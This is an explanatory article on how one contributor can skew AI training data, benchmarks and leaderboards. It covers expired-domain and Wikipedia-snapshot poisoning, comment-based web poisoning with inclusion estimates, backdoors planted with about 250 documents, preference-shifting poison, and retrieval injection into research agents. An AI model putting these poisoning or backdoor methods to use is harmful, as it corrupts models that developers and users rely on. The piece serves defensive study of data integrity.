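# How single contributors can skew AI training data, benchmarks and source rankings, and what limits them

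## What curated collections are and how one contributor can skew them

AI companies depend on material they did not produce. They train language models on text from a vast number of websites, adjust the models with ratings from users and paid workers, test them on questions that outsiders wrote, and compare them on public leaderboards. A curated collection is a body of such material for which many parties supply pieces and one party, the curator, decides which pieces to include and how much each counts. A contributor is one person or organisation that supplies pieces, however many accounts it uses. Sometimes a single contributor has far more influence on the result than the curator intended or noticed.

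Training data is the largest of these collections. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the text alone at more than 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It lists Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), OpenAI's own crawler, third-party datasets, conversations from ChatGPT and Codex users who have not opted out, text from older models, and work by vendors and hired professionals. Anthropic describes a similar mix for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company as also naming data-labelling services and paid contractors for the earlier Claude 4 models.

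Outsiders often can't tell how many contributors a model's training data has, let alone how much any one of them matters. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 model releases. Of the 27 that anyone can download but whose training materials are mostly closed, only five came with an adequate explanation of how the developer acquired its data. Meta's report on its first Llama model listed the data sources and their proportions, but its later Llama reports give no equivalent breakdown.

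An evaluation set is a list of questions or tasks, with an answer key, that developers use to test models. Its contributors are the people who write and check the questions. A leaderboard ranks models. Its contributors are the developers who enter models and, on sites such as LMArena, members of the public who compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one.

A source ranking orders websites, repositories or datasets to help a curator decide what to collect or trust. *Hubs or Fringes* (2026), for example, is about choosing training text by "web graph centrality", roughly how well connected a page or site is in the network of links. Anyone who can place a link contributes to such a ranking.

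The collections also affect one another. A source ranking affects which pages enter the training data, and test scores affect which training data a developer keeps. The Allen Institute for AI built its Olmo 3 models partly this way. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite of benchmarks for guiding development decisions using small trial models. A flawed test can therefore lead a developer to build a flawed model.

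### How a language model is made

A language model is a large set of numbers, its weights, together with code that uses them to predict the next token of a text. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and slightly adjusts the weights after each prediction. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early guesses are close to random, and they improve over millions of sentences. The pretrained model can continue a text but doesn't reliably answer a question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives a pretrained Llama model an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model completes it with George W. Bush's name, then continues with scraps of unrelated web text. Developers fix this in post-training. They first train the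 model on example answers to instructions. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Many developers now add training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

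The training stage a document enters can matter as much as its length, because the stages differ greatly in size. Ettinger and colleagues used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining and 100 billion for a "midtraining" stage that concentrates on mathematics, code and general knowledge. The same document makes up a share of the midtraining mix about 59 times as large as its share of the pretraining mix.

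### Influence

A contributor's influence is the most that a result can change when someone swaps that contributor's input for anything else and leaves all other input alone. Let A be the aggregation rule, meaning the procedure that turns many contributions into one score, ranking or model. Let x_i be what contributor i supplies and x_−i what everyone else supplies. Then

influence of i under A = max | A(x_i, x_−i) − A(x_i′, x_−i) |

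where the maximum runs over every possible x_i, x_i′ and x_−i. For rankings and trained models some other distance has to replace the subtraction, such as the number of places a model moves, or the share of prompts on which its answer changes.

Suppose ten people score a film from 0 to 100 and a site publishes the average. Each person's influence, the most they can move the average by changing their score, is 10 points. With a thousand raters it is 0.1 points, and with only one it is the full 100. Having only one rater is common in large collections. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Sparse Voting* that when there are far more items than honest raters can cover, some items will have no honest rater, and a single malicious rater can then choose their scores. Taking the median, the standard protection against outliers, doesn't help because the median of one score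 is that score. They propose that the rule for combining scores should guarantee that removing any one rater changes no item's score by more than a fixed amount L. F malicious raters can then move a score by at most F·L. Changing one rater's input is equivalent to removing a rater and adding another, so each rater's influence under such a rule is at most 2L.

This is a worst-case definition of influence. Other fields use the word for milder quantities. In voting theory, a voter's influence is the probability that they decide the outcome, as *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) explains. If 101 people vote by tossing fair coins and the majority wins, that probability is about 8% for each voter. Under the worst-case definition, each voter has complete control, because the other 100 might split evenly. The average probability is a sensible measure of a voter's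 power in an ordinary election, but a poor measure of the power of a contributor who can look at the collection first and then act where everyone else is evenly split or absent.

Statisticians also use "influence functions" to estimate how a fitted result shifts when the weight of one data point changes slightly. These are good for finding where a dataset is fragile, but a small value doesn't rule out a large change in the result if data is replaced outright.

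### The Bradley–Terry score

Both leaderboards and reward models usually rest on one formula for turning pairwise choices into scores, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each competitor i gets a strength θi, and

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θi − θj)))

If model i has strength θi = 1.4 and model j has strength θj = 1.0, the gap is 0.4 and model i should win about 60% of votes between the two. Equal strengths give 50%. Only the gap matters, so a curator can set one model's strength to zero and measure the others relative to it. The curator then chooses the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

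One contributor can reverse the order of two closely matched models. If two models have met 100 times and the first has won 55, the fitted gap between their scores is ln(55/45), or about 0.2. If one person cast ten of those 55 votes and had instead voted the other way, the count would be 45 to 55, the gap would be about −0.2 and the order would reverse. A new model's score is even easier to skew. If its only votes are ten wins from one contributor, no finite score fits best, because a higher θ always makes ten straight wins more probable. That contributor's influence has no upper limit unless the curator adds a correction that pulls scores towards the middle.

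A ranking based on many votes can still depend on a few of them. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) analyzed 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena) and found that reversing three of them, or deleting five, changed which model ranked first. They used the whole dataset to calculate which votes to change, and the same number of random changes barely affected the overall ranking. The result shows that the top model had a narrow lead, but it doesn't mean that any three careless voters could have changed the order.

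In RLHF, the reward model gives each answer a to a prompt x a score r(x, a), and the probability that a labeller prefers one answer to another is the same function of the difference between their scores. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls this the default objective for training reward models on pairwise preferences. Unlike a leaderboard, which stores one number per model, a reward model computes its score from the text, so a labeller who always prefers the more flattering answer can raise the scores of flattering answers to prompts that nobody rated.

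### Items, votes and identities

A contributor can influence a collection through items, votes and identities. Items are what it adds to the collection, such as documents, test questions or model entries. Votes are its judgments on other people's items. Identities are the accounts, web domains or company names it uses. Most defences limit only one of these, and limiting one may not limit the others.

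Google's VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights, shows how a limit on each item's influence can fail to limit a contributor with many items. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, trained it with differential privacy, a technique that adds noise during training so that no single record can change the outcome much. Their guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens. Adding or removing that sequence changes the probability of any given training result by a factor of at most e², about 7.4, apart from a tiny chance of failure. However, the pipeline could include the same document up to seven times, and each repeated sequence counts as a separate unit. The standard argument multiplies the exponent by the number of units, so for seven copies the factor grows to e¹⁴, about 1.2 million, which is too weak a guarantee to be useful. The real effect of those copies may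 well be small, but the proof no longer rules out a large one. The guarantee is weaker still for a website owner with thousands of pages.

This problem is well known in privacy research. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) observes that when a privacy guarantee applies to each record, people who contribute more records get weaker protection. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) recommends treating everything a user supplied as a single unit if one person may have many records. It also describes a "replace-one" form of the guarantee, which compares two datasets that differ by one substitution. When the unit is a whole contributor, this is the same comparison used in the definition of influence.

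A leaderboard may cap each visitor's votes but still let one developer enter many models. The models entered can affect how the others rank. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that removing a single influential model, with all its matches, can reorder much of the rest of the leaderboard.

Identities are the hardest of the three to limit, because software can count accounts but can't easily count people. In a Sybil attack, one contributor uses false identities to pose as many. If a rule lets each account move a score by at most L, someone with 500 accounts can move it by up to 500·L without breaking the rule. False accounts are plentiful; Allouah and colleagues cite Facebook's removal of 15 billion of them in two years. Web domains can also serve as false identities. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that $60 would have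 bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in either of two large public datasets. A cap on images per website would have treated one buyer's domains as unrelated sources.

Checking that each account belongs to a different real person would stop Sybil attacks, but it would not stop one verified person from writing ten thousand articles.

### Manipulation, gaming and honest error

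Some contributors want to do damage. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. A poisoned document is one that somebody adds to that data to change what the model does. The aim is often a backdoor, which is behaviour that the model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. NIST gives the example of an image classifier that returns the attacker's chosen label whenever a small white square appears in the picture. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor because they don't contain the trigger. An attacker may need few poisoned documents to create a backdoor, and about 250 were enough in one set of experiments.

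Other contributors only want a result that suits them. A developer may test many versions of a model and publish only the best score, fans of a product may rig votes for it, and a labeller may exaggerate a rating. Suppose four people rate an answer at 40 and a fifth thinks it deserves 70. If the fifth rater reports 70, the average is 46. Reporting 100 raises the average to 52, which is closer to the score that rater wanted. The median is 40 in both cases. A rule is strategyproof if no contributor can ever gain by misreporting.

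Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed that two existing methods for training on the ratings of people who disagree are not strategyproof, meaning that a labeller can gain by misreporting their preferences. For one of these methods, they built a case in which a single labeller makes the final model almost arbitrarily bad for the group by overstating a preference about a feature of the answers that nobody, including that labeller, cares about. They also showed that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k labellers can, in the worst case, deliver only 1/k of the benefit that the best policy would bring the group. The proof draws on a classic voting theorem, which says that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Following one fixed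 voter is strategyproof because that voter has no reason to lie and nobody else's vote counts, but it gives that voter all the influence. Making a rule strategyproof therefore doesn't necessarily limit how much influence one person has.

Contributors can skew a collection without meaning to. Raters get bored and click at random, and some reviewers are harsher than others, so whether a paper is accepted may depend on who reviews it. These errors do limited harm when they are spread across many people. Carlini and colleagues note that modern networks tolerate a great deal of random noise in their labels, whereas deliberate poisoning has worked with as little as 0.001% of a dataset. But one prolific contributor's mistakes tend to skew in the same direction and can fill a whole section of a collection, as when a single editor with a poor command of Scots wrote a large share of the Scots Wikipedia.

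All three depend on the same weakness, a rule that gives one contributor's input too much weight, but remedies designed for one motive don't carry over to the others. A filter for malicious text will probably miss a sincere mistake. A strategyproof rule gives a saboteur no reason to stop, because saboteurs aren't trying to get a preferred score. A limit on influence applies whatever the contributor's motive, but it also limits a contributor who knows more than everyone else.

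## How web pages become training text, and where one party can insert material

Anyone who owns a website, or can post on someone else's, may contribute to a language model's training data. However, the programs that turn web pages into training text discard most pages. The inclusion probability of a piece of text is the chance that it reaches the final training data once it is on a web page. This probability depends on several steps that different organisations control.

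### From web page to training text

The process starts with a crawler, a program that downloads pages and follows their links to find more. Some developers run their own, and many also rely on Common Crawl. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, the collection behind the Olmo 3 models, and all the documents in two other open collections, DCLM and FineWeb. A site owner can ask crawlers to stay away, limit how fast they download, or forbid crawling in the site's terms. Common Crawl saves a page's HTML as the server sends it, without running scripts, so the saved copy lacks any text that a script would add in a reader's browser.

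An extraction tool then strips out menus, navigation links and other clutter and keeps the main text. The developer chooses the tool. Dolma 3 and DCLM both use Resiliparse, which usually keeps readers' comments.

The developer also chooses the filters. Dolma 3's pipeline begins with simple rules, or heuristic filters, which drop pages that come from blocklisted addresses, have an unsuitable length, or contain too many symbols or too much repetition. A language filter keeps a page only if a classifier gives it a more than 65% probability of being in English and it contains at least two very common English words. A quality filter then scores each remaining page and keeps those above a threshold that depends on the page's topic. Developers typically train quality classifiers to favour pages that resemble Wikipedia or educational material, and these classifiers don't check facts. In one of Graf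 and colleagues' simulations, a page with a comment saying that gravity does not exist in Australia scored about 300 times the threshold for its topic.

Deduplication removes repeated documents. If the software compares whole documents, the same comment under a thousand different articles doesn't count as a duplicate.

The site owner controls who can write on a page, the crawler's operator controls which pages to save and in what form, and the developer controls nearly everything after that. An outsider who posts a comment controls none of these steps and cannot be sure the page will reach the training data. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues found two ways around that uncertainty, and both rely on knowing in advance what a dataset will contain.

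### Links that changed hands

Large image datasets often come as a list of web links with a caption for each image. Storing and sharing billions of images would be expensive and raise copyright and privacy problems, so each developer downloads the images from the original websites, sometimes years after the curator compiled the list. In the meantime, some domain names expire, and anyone can buy them. The buyer can then put any image at the old address, and it will enter the dataset under the old caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the curator and the developer see different content at the same link.

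For $60, a buyer could have gained control of 0.01% of a dataset's images, which is about 41,000 in LAION-400M or 75,000 in COYO-700M. Even when COYO-700M was released in August 2022, 0.1% of its images were on domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total, because its curators had spent nearly a year collecting links and some of the earliest had gone stale.

How much the weakness matters depends on whether people still download the images, so the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without serving any images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

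The researchers also checked whether anyone had already done this by searching for domains that had changed both owners and images. They had the original images for Conceptual Captions 3M, where the only match belonged to a speculator who had replaced every image with an advert. In LAION-400M, millions of domains hosted at least one changed image. The researchers checked a few thousand of these domains, and none looked malicious.

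After Carlini and colleagues warned the curators, those of six datasets added cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of the original files that let a downloader detect any alteration. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download tool, but developers have to switch it on. LAION (2024), the non-profit behind the LAION datasets, says it computed hashes for LAION-5B in 2023 because of the study. It withdrew that dataset in December 2023 because the Stanford Internet Observatory had found links to suspected child sexual abuse images. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion links. The hashes helped with the clean-up, since LAION could compare them with child-protection organisations' lists without opening any images. Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, has replaced a copy of the original with a notice, *Access to this dataset has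 been disabled*, that directs users to the new version.

| Dataset | Links | Minimum share of images buyable for $1,000 in 2023 | Reported changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 3.3 million | 0.08% | Hashes added |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 0.12% | Hashes added |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.05% | Hashes added |
| LAION-5B (three parts) | 5.8 billion | 0.01–0.02% | Hashes added; later withdrawn and replaced by Re-LAION-5B |
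| COYO-700M | 747 million | 0.10% | None; has only approximate fingerprints, which an attacker can fool |
| VGG Face | 2.6 million | 0.17% | None |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 0.61% | None; already had hashes, but most download scripts ignored them |
| PubFig | 60,000 | 0.32% | None; already had hashes, but most download scripts ignored them |

Three large image datasets released after the first version of the study, including OBELISC, still had no cryptographic hashes when Carlini and colleagues revised the study.

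Text from Common Crawl doesn't have this weakness, because Common Crawl distributes the saved pages themselves and every developer gets the same copy. But each copy preserves whatever was on the page when it was saved, including vandalism.

### Edits caught in a Wikipedia snapshot

Developers who train on Wikipedia generally use official snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, so a bad edit made at a random time will probably be gone before the snapshot software copies the article. When Carlini and colleagues studied the snapshots, a new one came out twice a month, and the software copied articles in a fixed order over nearly a day. The researchers could predict when it would reach a given article, in most cases to within about 30 minutes. Someone who made an edit just before that moment, which the researchers call frontrunning, could get it into the snapshot,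 where it would stay even if an editor reversed it on the live site minutes later.

An edit can fail because it comes after the software has copied the article, or so early that an editor reverses it first. The researchers studied 18 months of past edits, without making any themselves, and found that about 32% of reversals took more than an hour. From this and the errors in their predictions, they estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits would get into the English snapshot with the best timing.

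The researchers say an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, but add that limits on rapid editing and bans on abusive accounts would probably prevent anyone from reaching that share. The figure is more useful as a cautious estimate of the chance that one well-timed edit succeeds. Repeated attempts on the same article would improve the odds.

Other languages were often more exposed than English. Of the 35 the researchers analysed, 22 had a higher success rate, and the highest was 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes it easier to predict when a page will be copied. Training sets for these languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

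The snapshot system has since changed, though apparently not because of this research. Wikimedia (2026), the organisation that runs Wikipedia, ended the mid-month snapshots in January and began recommending a new set of files, which it says are more stable. It is keeping the older file of current articles, which many tools use. The new files come from a central table of page text that Wikimedia updates daily.

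Monthly snapshots halve the number of opportunities to insert material. Whether the new files are harder to poison depends on whether an outsider can predict when an edit enters the table, and whether a bad edit can stay in the published file after an editor has reversed it. Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order or holding back each snapshot while editors review it, but Wikimedia hasn't announced either remedy.

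### Comments on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues studied a contributor who posts comments across the web without knowing which pages any developer will use. They scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and detected comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced the comments on saved pages with invented questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the extraction tool and filters used for Dolma 3. They posted nothing on live websites.

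| Step | Who controls it | Share passing, of pages that reached this step | Left from 100,000 crawled pages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Page has comments | Site owner | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Comment survives text extraction | Developer or data supplier | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes heuristic filters | Developer | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes English filter | Developer | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes quality filter | Developer | 47.1% | 134 |

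Deduplication made no difference. The three filters together let through 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471, or about 5.5%, so the estimated inclusion probability is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but these factors don't produce it.)

Each percentage applies only to pages that passed the steps before it. The 71.9% is a share of pages with comments, and the 5.5% is a share of pages whose comments survived extraction. The calculation starts from pages that Common Crawl has already saved, so it leaves out the chance that the crawler never visits a page or visits before the comment is posted.

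The 3.4% is probably too high an estimate of the share of pages where a stranger could post. It counts pages with comments, but some of those sites require an account, block automated posts or have moderators who delete spam. In the paper's breakdown by platform, only about 23% of pages with comments accept posts without an account. If the rest were completely closed, the inclusion probability would fall to about 0.03%. That adjustment is rough because people who want to spread a message can create accounts, and because the breakdown must come from a different scan: it lists 372,883 pages with comments, about twice the whole sample of 181,857.

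Whether a comment survives filtering seems to depend mostly on the page around it. Graf and colleagues found that 7.2% of pages passed the filters with their original comments and 5.5% passed with invented ones, a difference they don't consider significant. They also had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this didn't significantly improve survival. These results make sense because the filters evaluate whole documents, and a few dozen words usually change a document very little. The filters therefore offer little protection against a false comment on a good page.

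These results are for one pipeline, and commercial developers may crawl different pages and filter them differently. Graf and colleagues expect the risk to be greater in languages with less text online, where a contributor could more easily supply a large share of the text.

### How many pages it would take

Getting 250 poisoned documents, which can be enough for a backdoor, into the final collection takes about 250/p pages, where p is the probability that each page is included. That is roughly 190,000 pages if p is 0.13%, and about 820,000 at the lower estimate of 0.03%, for pages that need no account. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which corresponds to inclusion probabilities from 0.25% down to 0.025%.

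These totals refer to pages drawn at random from the crawl, and 96.6% of such pages have no comments. Only about 6,300 of 190,000 pages would have them, so the contributor would have to post about 6,300 comments if every one reached the next crawl. The number would be higher because some comments would never appear and some pages would drop out, but it could still be far below 190,000. 250 short comments on other people's pages may not have the same effect as 250 documents written entirely by an attacker.

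Graf and colleagues also say that poisoning 0.13% of Common Crawl would affect more documents than Wikipedia contains, as Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. But the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages before filtering, while the 0.067% is a share of the documents left afterwards. Correcting for this strengthens the comparison. If 10% of crawled pages survived filtering, for example, 134 poisoned pages from an initial 100,000 would be 134 out of 10,000, or 1.3% of the finished collection.

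The bigger problem is that the 0.13% is a ceiling. To reach it, one contributor would have to post on every crawled page that has comments, which is 34 million pages for every billion crawled. The comparison is good evidence that comment sections give outsiders access to more documents than Wikipedia does, but it doesn't show how many of those documents one party could realistically change. It also counts documents rather than words, and a comment adds only a few dozen words to a page.

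### Adverts and rewriting

Programmatic adverts don't work as a way to get text into saved copies of other people's pages. Companies buy these adverts through automated auctions, and the adverts appear on a page without the site owner choosing them. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advert slots on 330,567 saved pages. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders and none contained a text advert, because scripts normally fetch the adverts after the page loads.

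They then loaded 10,000 of the pages in a browser that ran the scripts. Most ad slots filled, but 75.9% of them held a frame from another website, and browsers keep a frame's contents separate from the page's own text. A few slots contained readable text, but it was Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray code, none of it written by an advertiser. The test didn't cover sponsored articles or other adverts that the site owner approves.

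Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed the filters, asking GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. They tried four kinds of poison:

| Kind of poison | What the researchers looked for after rewriting | Share of pages where it survived |
| --- | --- | --- |
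| Claims that one company or product is better than a rival | The claim | 65.3% |
| Harmful answers linked to a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Random characters linked to a trigger | The trigger and the random characters | 1.2% |
| Word-for-word repetition of an instruction after a trigger | The repetition | 1.0% |

The harmful answers survived in 70.0% of pages, even though their triggers mostly disappeared. Rewriting therefore seems to defend well against backdoors that depend on an exact string of characters, but poorly against false claims in ordinary prose, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. If the rates simply multiply, rewriting reduces the inclusion probability of a false claim only from 0.13% to about 0.09%.

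### Real attempts to poison AI

Activists began openly organising to poison AI training data in 2026. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes Poison Fountain, a project launched in January, as a call for website owners to hide links to faulty computer code in their pages so that crawlers will collect the code. The organisers say they want to damage machine intelligence, which they consider a threat to the human species. A source told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

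A participating site owner controls entire pages, so the estimates for comments don't apply here. The faulty code would still have to pass the developer's filters. When the project launched, Landymore thought it was unclear how many sites would take part and whether AI companies could easily remove the material.

A Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI, also created in January, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Posts in a coordinated campaign falsely stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, and for a time the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated the claim. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its content is clearly satire. Companies also try to influence what AI systems say about them. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that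 the difference between poisoning and a brand campaign may depend on your perspective.

An AI search summary draws on web pages found when somebody asks a question, so it can repeat a false post without any change to the model's weights. That is probably what happened with DuckDuckGo and the rabies story, although AdNews describes the model as having absorbed it. Forsal.pl's *Czy można zmanipulować sztuczną inteligencję?* describes a June 2026 Cornell University study in which AI research agents also retrieved the text from the web while working on a task. One of the study's authors said that 13 words on a page such as a Reddit thread could make the agents produce spam or scams fairly consistently.

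It is less clear whether a Russian disinformation network called Pravda has influenced models through their training data. Forsal.pl quotes Mateusz Łabuz, a University of Hamburg researcher, as saying that popular models repeated the network's narratives in up to 33% of cases around the start of 2025. Łabuz was citing research by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Flooding the web with near-identical articles could affect both training data and what a chatbot finds when it searches the web, and the 33% figure alone isn't enough to separate the two effects.

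None of these cases shows that a poisoning campaign changed the weights of a deployed model. A model repeating a planted claim that appears nowhere else, with web search turned off, would be good evidence. A comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the planted pages would be better. Outsiders can't make that comparison for a commercial model, so Graf and colleagues trained their own small models with and without the planted text.

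## How many documents it takes to change a trained model

A planted document that reaches the training data may still have no effect on the model. Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned text an attacker needs as a percentage of the data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, and in most runs 0.1% of those tokens were poisoned. For a collection like GPT-6 Astra's, with more than 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be over 10 billion tokens. If attackers needed a fixed percentage, larger models would be safer, because developers train them on more data.

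Zhang and colleagues' experiment couldn't test that assumption. They trained all their models on the same amount of data, so 0.1% was always 100 million tokens.

### A fixed number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, using the same three counts at every dataset size. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. Each size got about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for making good use of a computing budget, and the two smaller sizes also trained on half and double that amount. They ran every combination of model size, dataset size and poison count three times, training 72 models in total.

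Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. The researchers counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase passed 200 at every model size, and with 100 the backdoor failed at every size.

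The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. The last column below gives approximate values from Anthropic's charts of the results.

| Model's weights | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents | Increase in perplexity late in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
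| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The smallest model had the largest share of poison and the weakest effect, the opposite of what the percentage assumption predicts.

The charts also show why 100 documents failed. In the 7-billion and 13-billion models, perplexity stayed almost flat until the model had seen 100 to 125 poisoned documents, then climbed steeply. In the 600-million model, it climbed somewhere between 150 and 250. A run with only 100 ends before the climb starts. Souly and colleagues tried no numbers between 100 and 250, so 250 is the smallest number that worked in their tests, and the true minimum may be lower.

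In the main comparison, larger models were also trained on more data. Larger models may learn faster from each example, which could have offset the dilution of the poisoned documents. The extra runs on half and double the data help separate the two effects. For a given model size, a fourfold difference in clean data hardly changed the number of poisoned documents at which the climb began.

Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, allowed a test over a wider range. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests, while the poisoned examples taught it to comply when a trigger was present. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and fitted this formula to the results:

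success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. Under the formula, an 80% success rate requires about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000, so the required share falls from 3% to 0.034%. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one shouldn't be trusted far outside the tested range. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a paper on backdoors planted in fine-tuning, also says that a small number of poisoned examples often determines whether such attacks succeed.

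### Why the count could matter more than the share

The simplest explanation is that the trigger appears almost nowhere in clean text, so the model has almost no examples of normal text following it. Adding clean documents makes the poisoned ones rarer without teaching the model anything different about the trigger.

Another experiment by Souly and colleagues fits this explanation. They took three copies of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, each saved at a different point in its original training. They then trained each copy on a few batches of text poisoned to make the model switch from English to German. (A batch is the set of examples a model processes before each adjustment to its weights.) All three copies learned this backdoor after about four batches, although one had already been trained on four times as much clean text as another.

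The researchers also suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned data to learn the backdoor, because it needed more poisoned examples in total when they packed more into each batch. A few hundred documents scattered through a huge dataset mostly fall into separate batches, so they produce a few hundred adjustments however many clean batches come between them. The size of each adjustment, which depends on the learning rate, matters too. In fine-tuning tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers lowered the learning rate to a sixteenth. The number of documents needed therefore depends on the training method.

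Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a mathematical explanation based on a single artificial neuron. An attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a share π of one class of examples and relabels them. As π shrinks, the strength needed for a given success rate grows as π^(−1/2) if the neuron's features are fixed, but only as π^(−1/4) if it can adapt them to the data. Cutting π to a hundredth therefore requires a trigger 10 times as strong with fixed features, but only about 3.2 times as strong with adaptive ones. Small networks trained on image datasets also needed weaker triggers when they could adapt their features.

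This helps explain why dilution protects models less than older theory suggested, but it doesn't predict that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant. The poisoned share of the training data fell about 22-fold between Souly and colleagues' smallest and largest models, so the second formula would require a trigger about 2.2 times as strong. They used the same trigger throughout, and it worked just as well.

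### Changing a model's preferences without a trigger

Some contributors want to change what a model tells every user, such as which company makes better aircraft. This requires no trigger, but the planted text has to compete with honest text on the same subject.

Graf and colleagues tested this with three pairs of names: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. They wrote short questions and answers favouring the first name in each pair and mixed them into the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, trained on about 40 tokens per weight. They then measured how much each model preferred a new answer favouring the first name to the same answer with the names swapped. Unpoisoned models scored between 52% and 55%. The table gives the increase in percentage points, and the last column gives the fraction of that increase that remained after instruction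 tuning on clean example conversations.

| Model's weights | Poison at 0.001% of tokens | Poison at 0.01% | Poison at 0.1% | Fraction remaining after tuning (0.1% runs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | 40% |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | 28% |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | 25% |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | 14% |

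Larger models trained on more data, so the same share contained more poison, which may explain why they seem far more vulnerable at the lowest share. Models that received similar amounts of poison had similar shifts in their preferences, even when the shares differed about tenfold. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% both received between 260,000 and 285,000 tokens of poison, and their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points. With ten times as much poison in each, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points.

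So the count may matter more than the share here too, at least before instruction tuning. But these are only two comparisons, and the models differ in size as well as data. The claims were also easy to plant, since ordinary web pages probably contain few direct answers to such questions. A false claim about something that millions of pages describe correctly might need much more text. The 260,000 tokens used here already equal about 5,000 comments of roughly 50 tokens each, far more than a few hundred.

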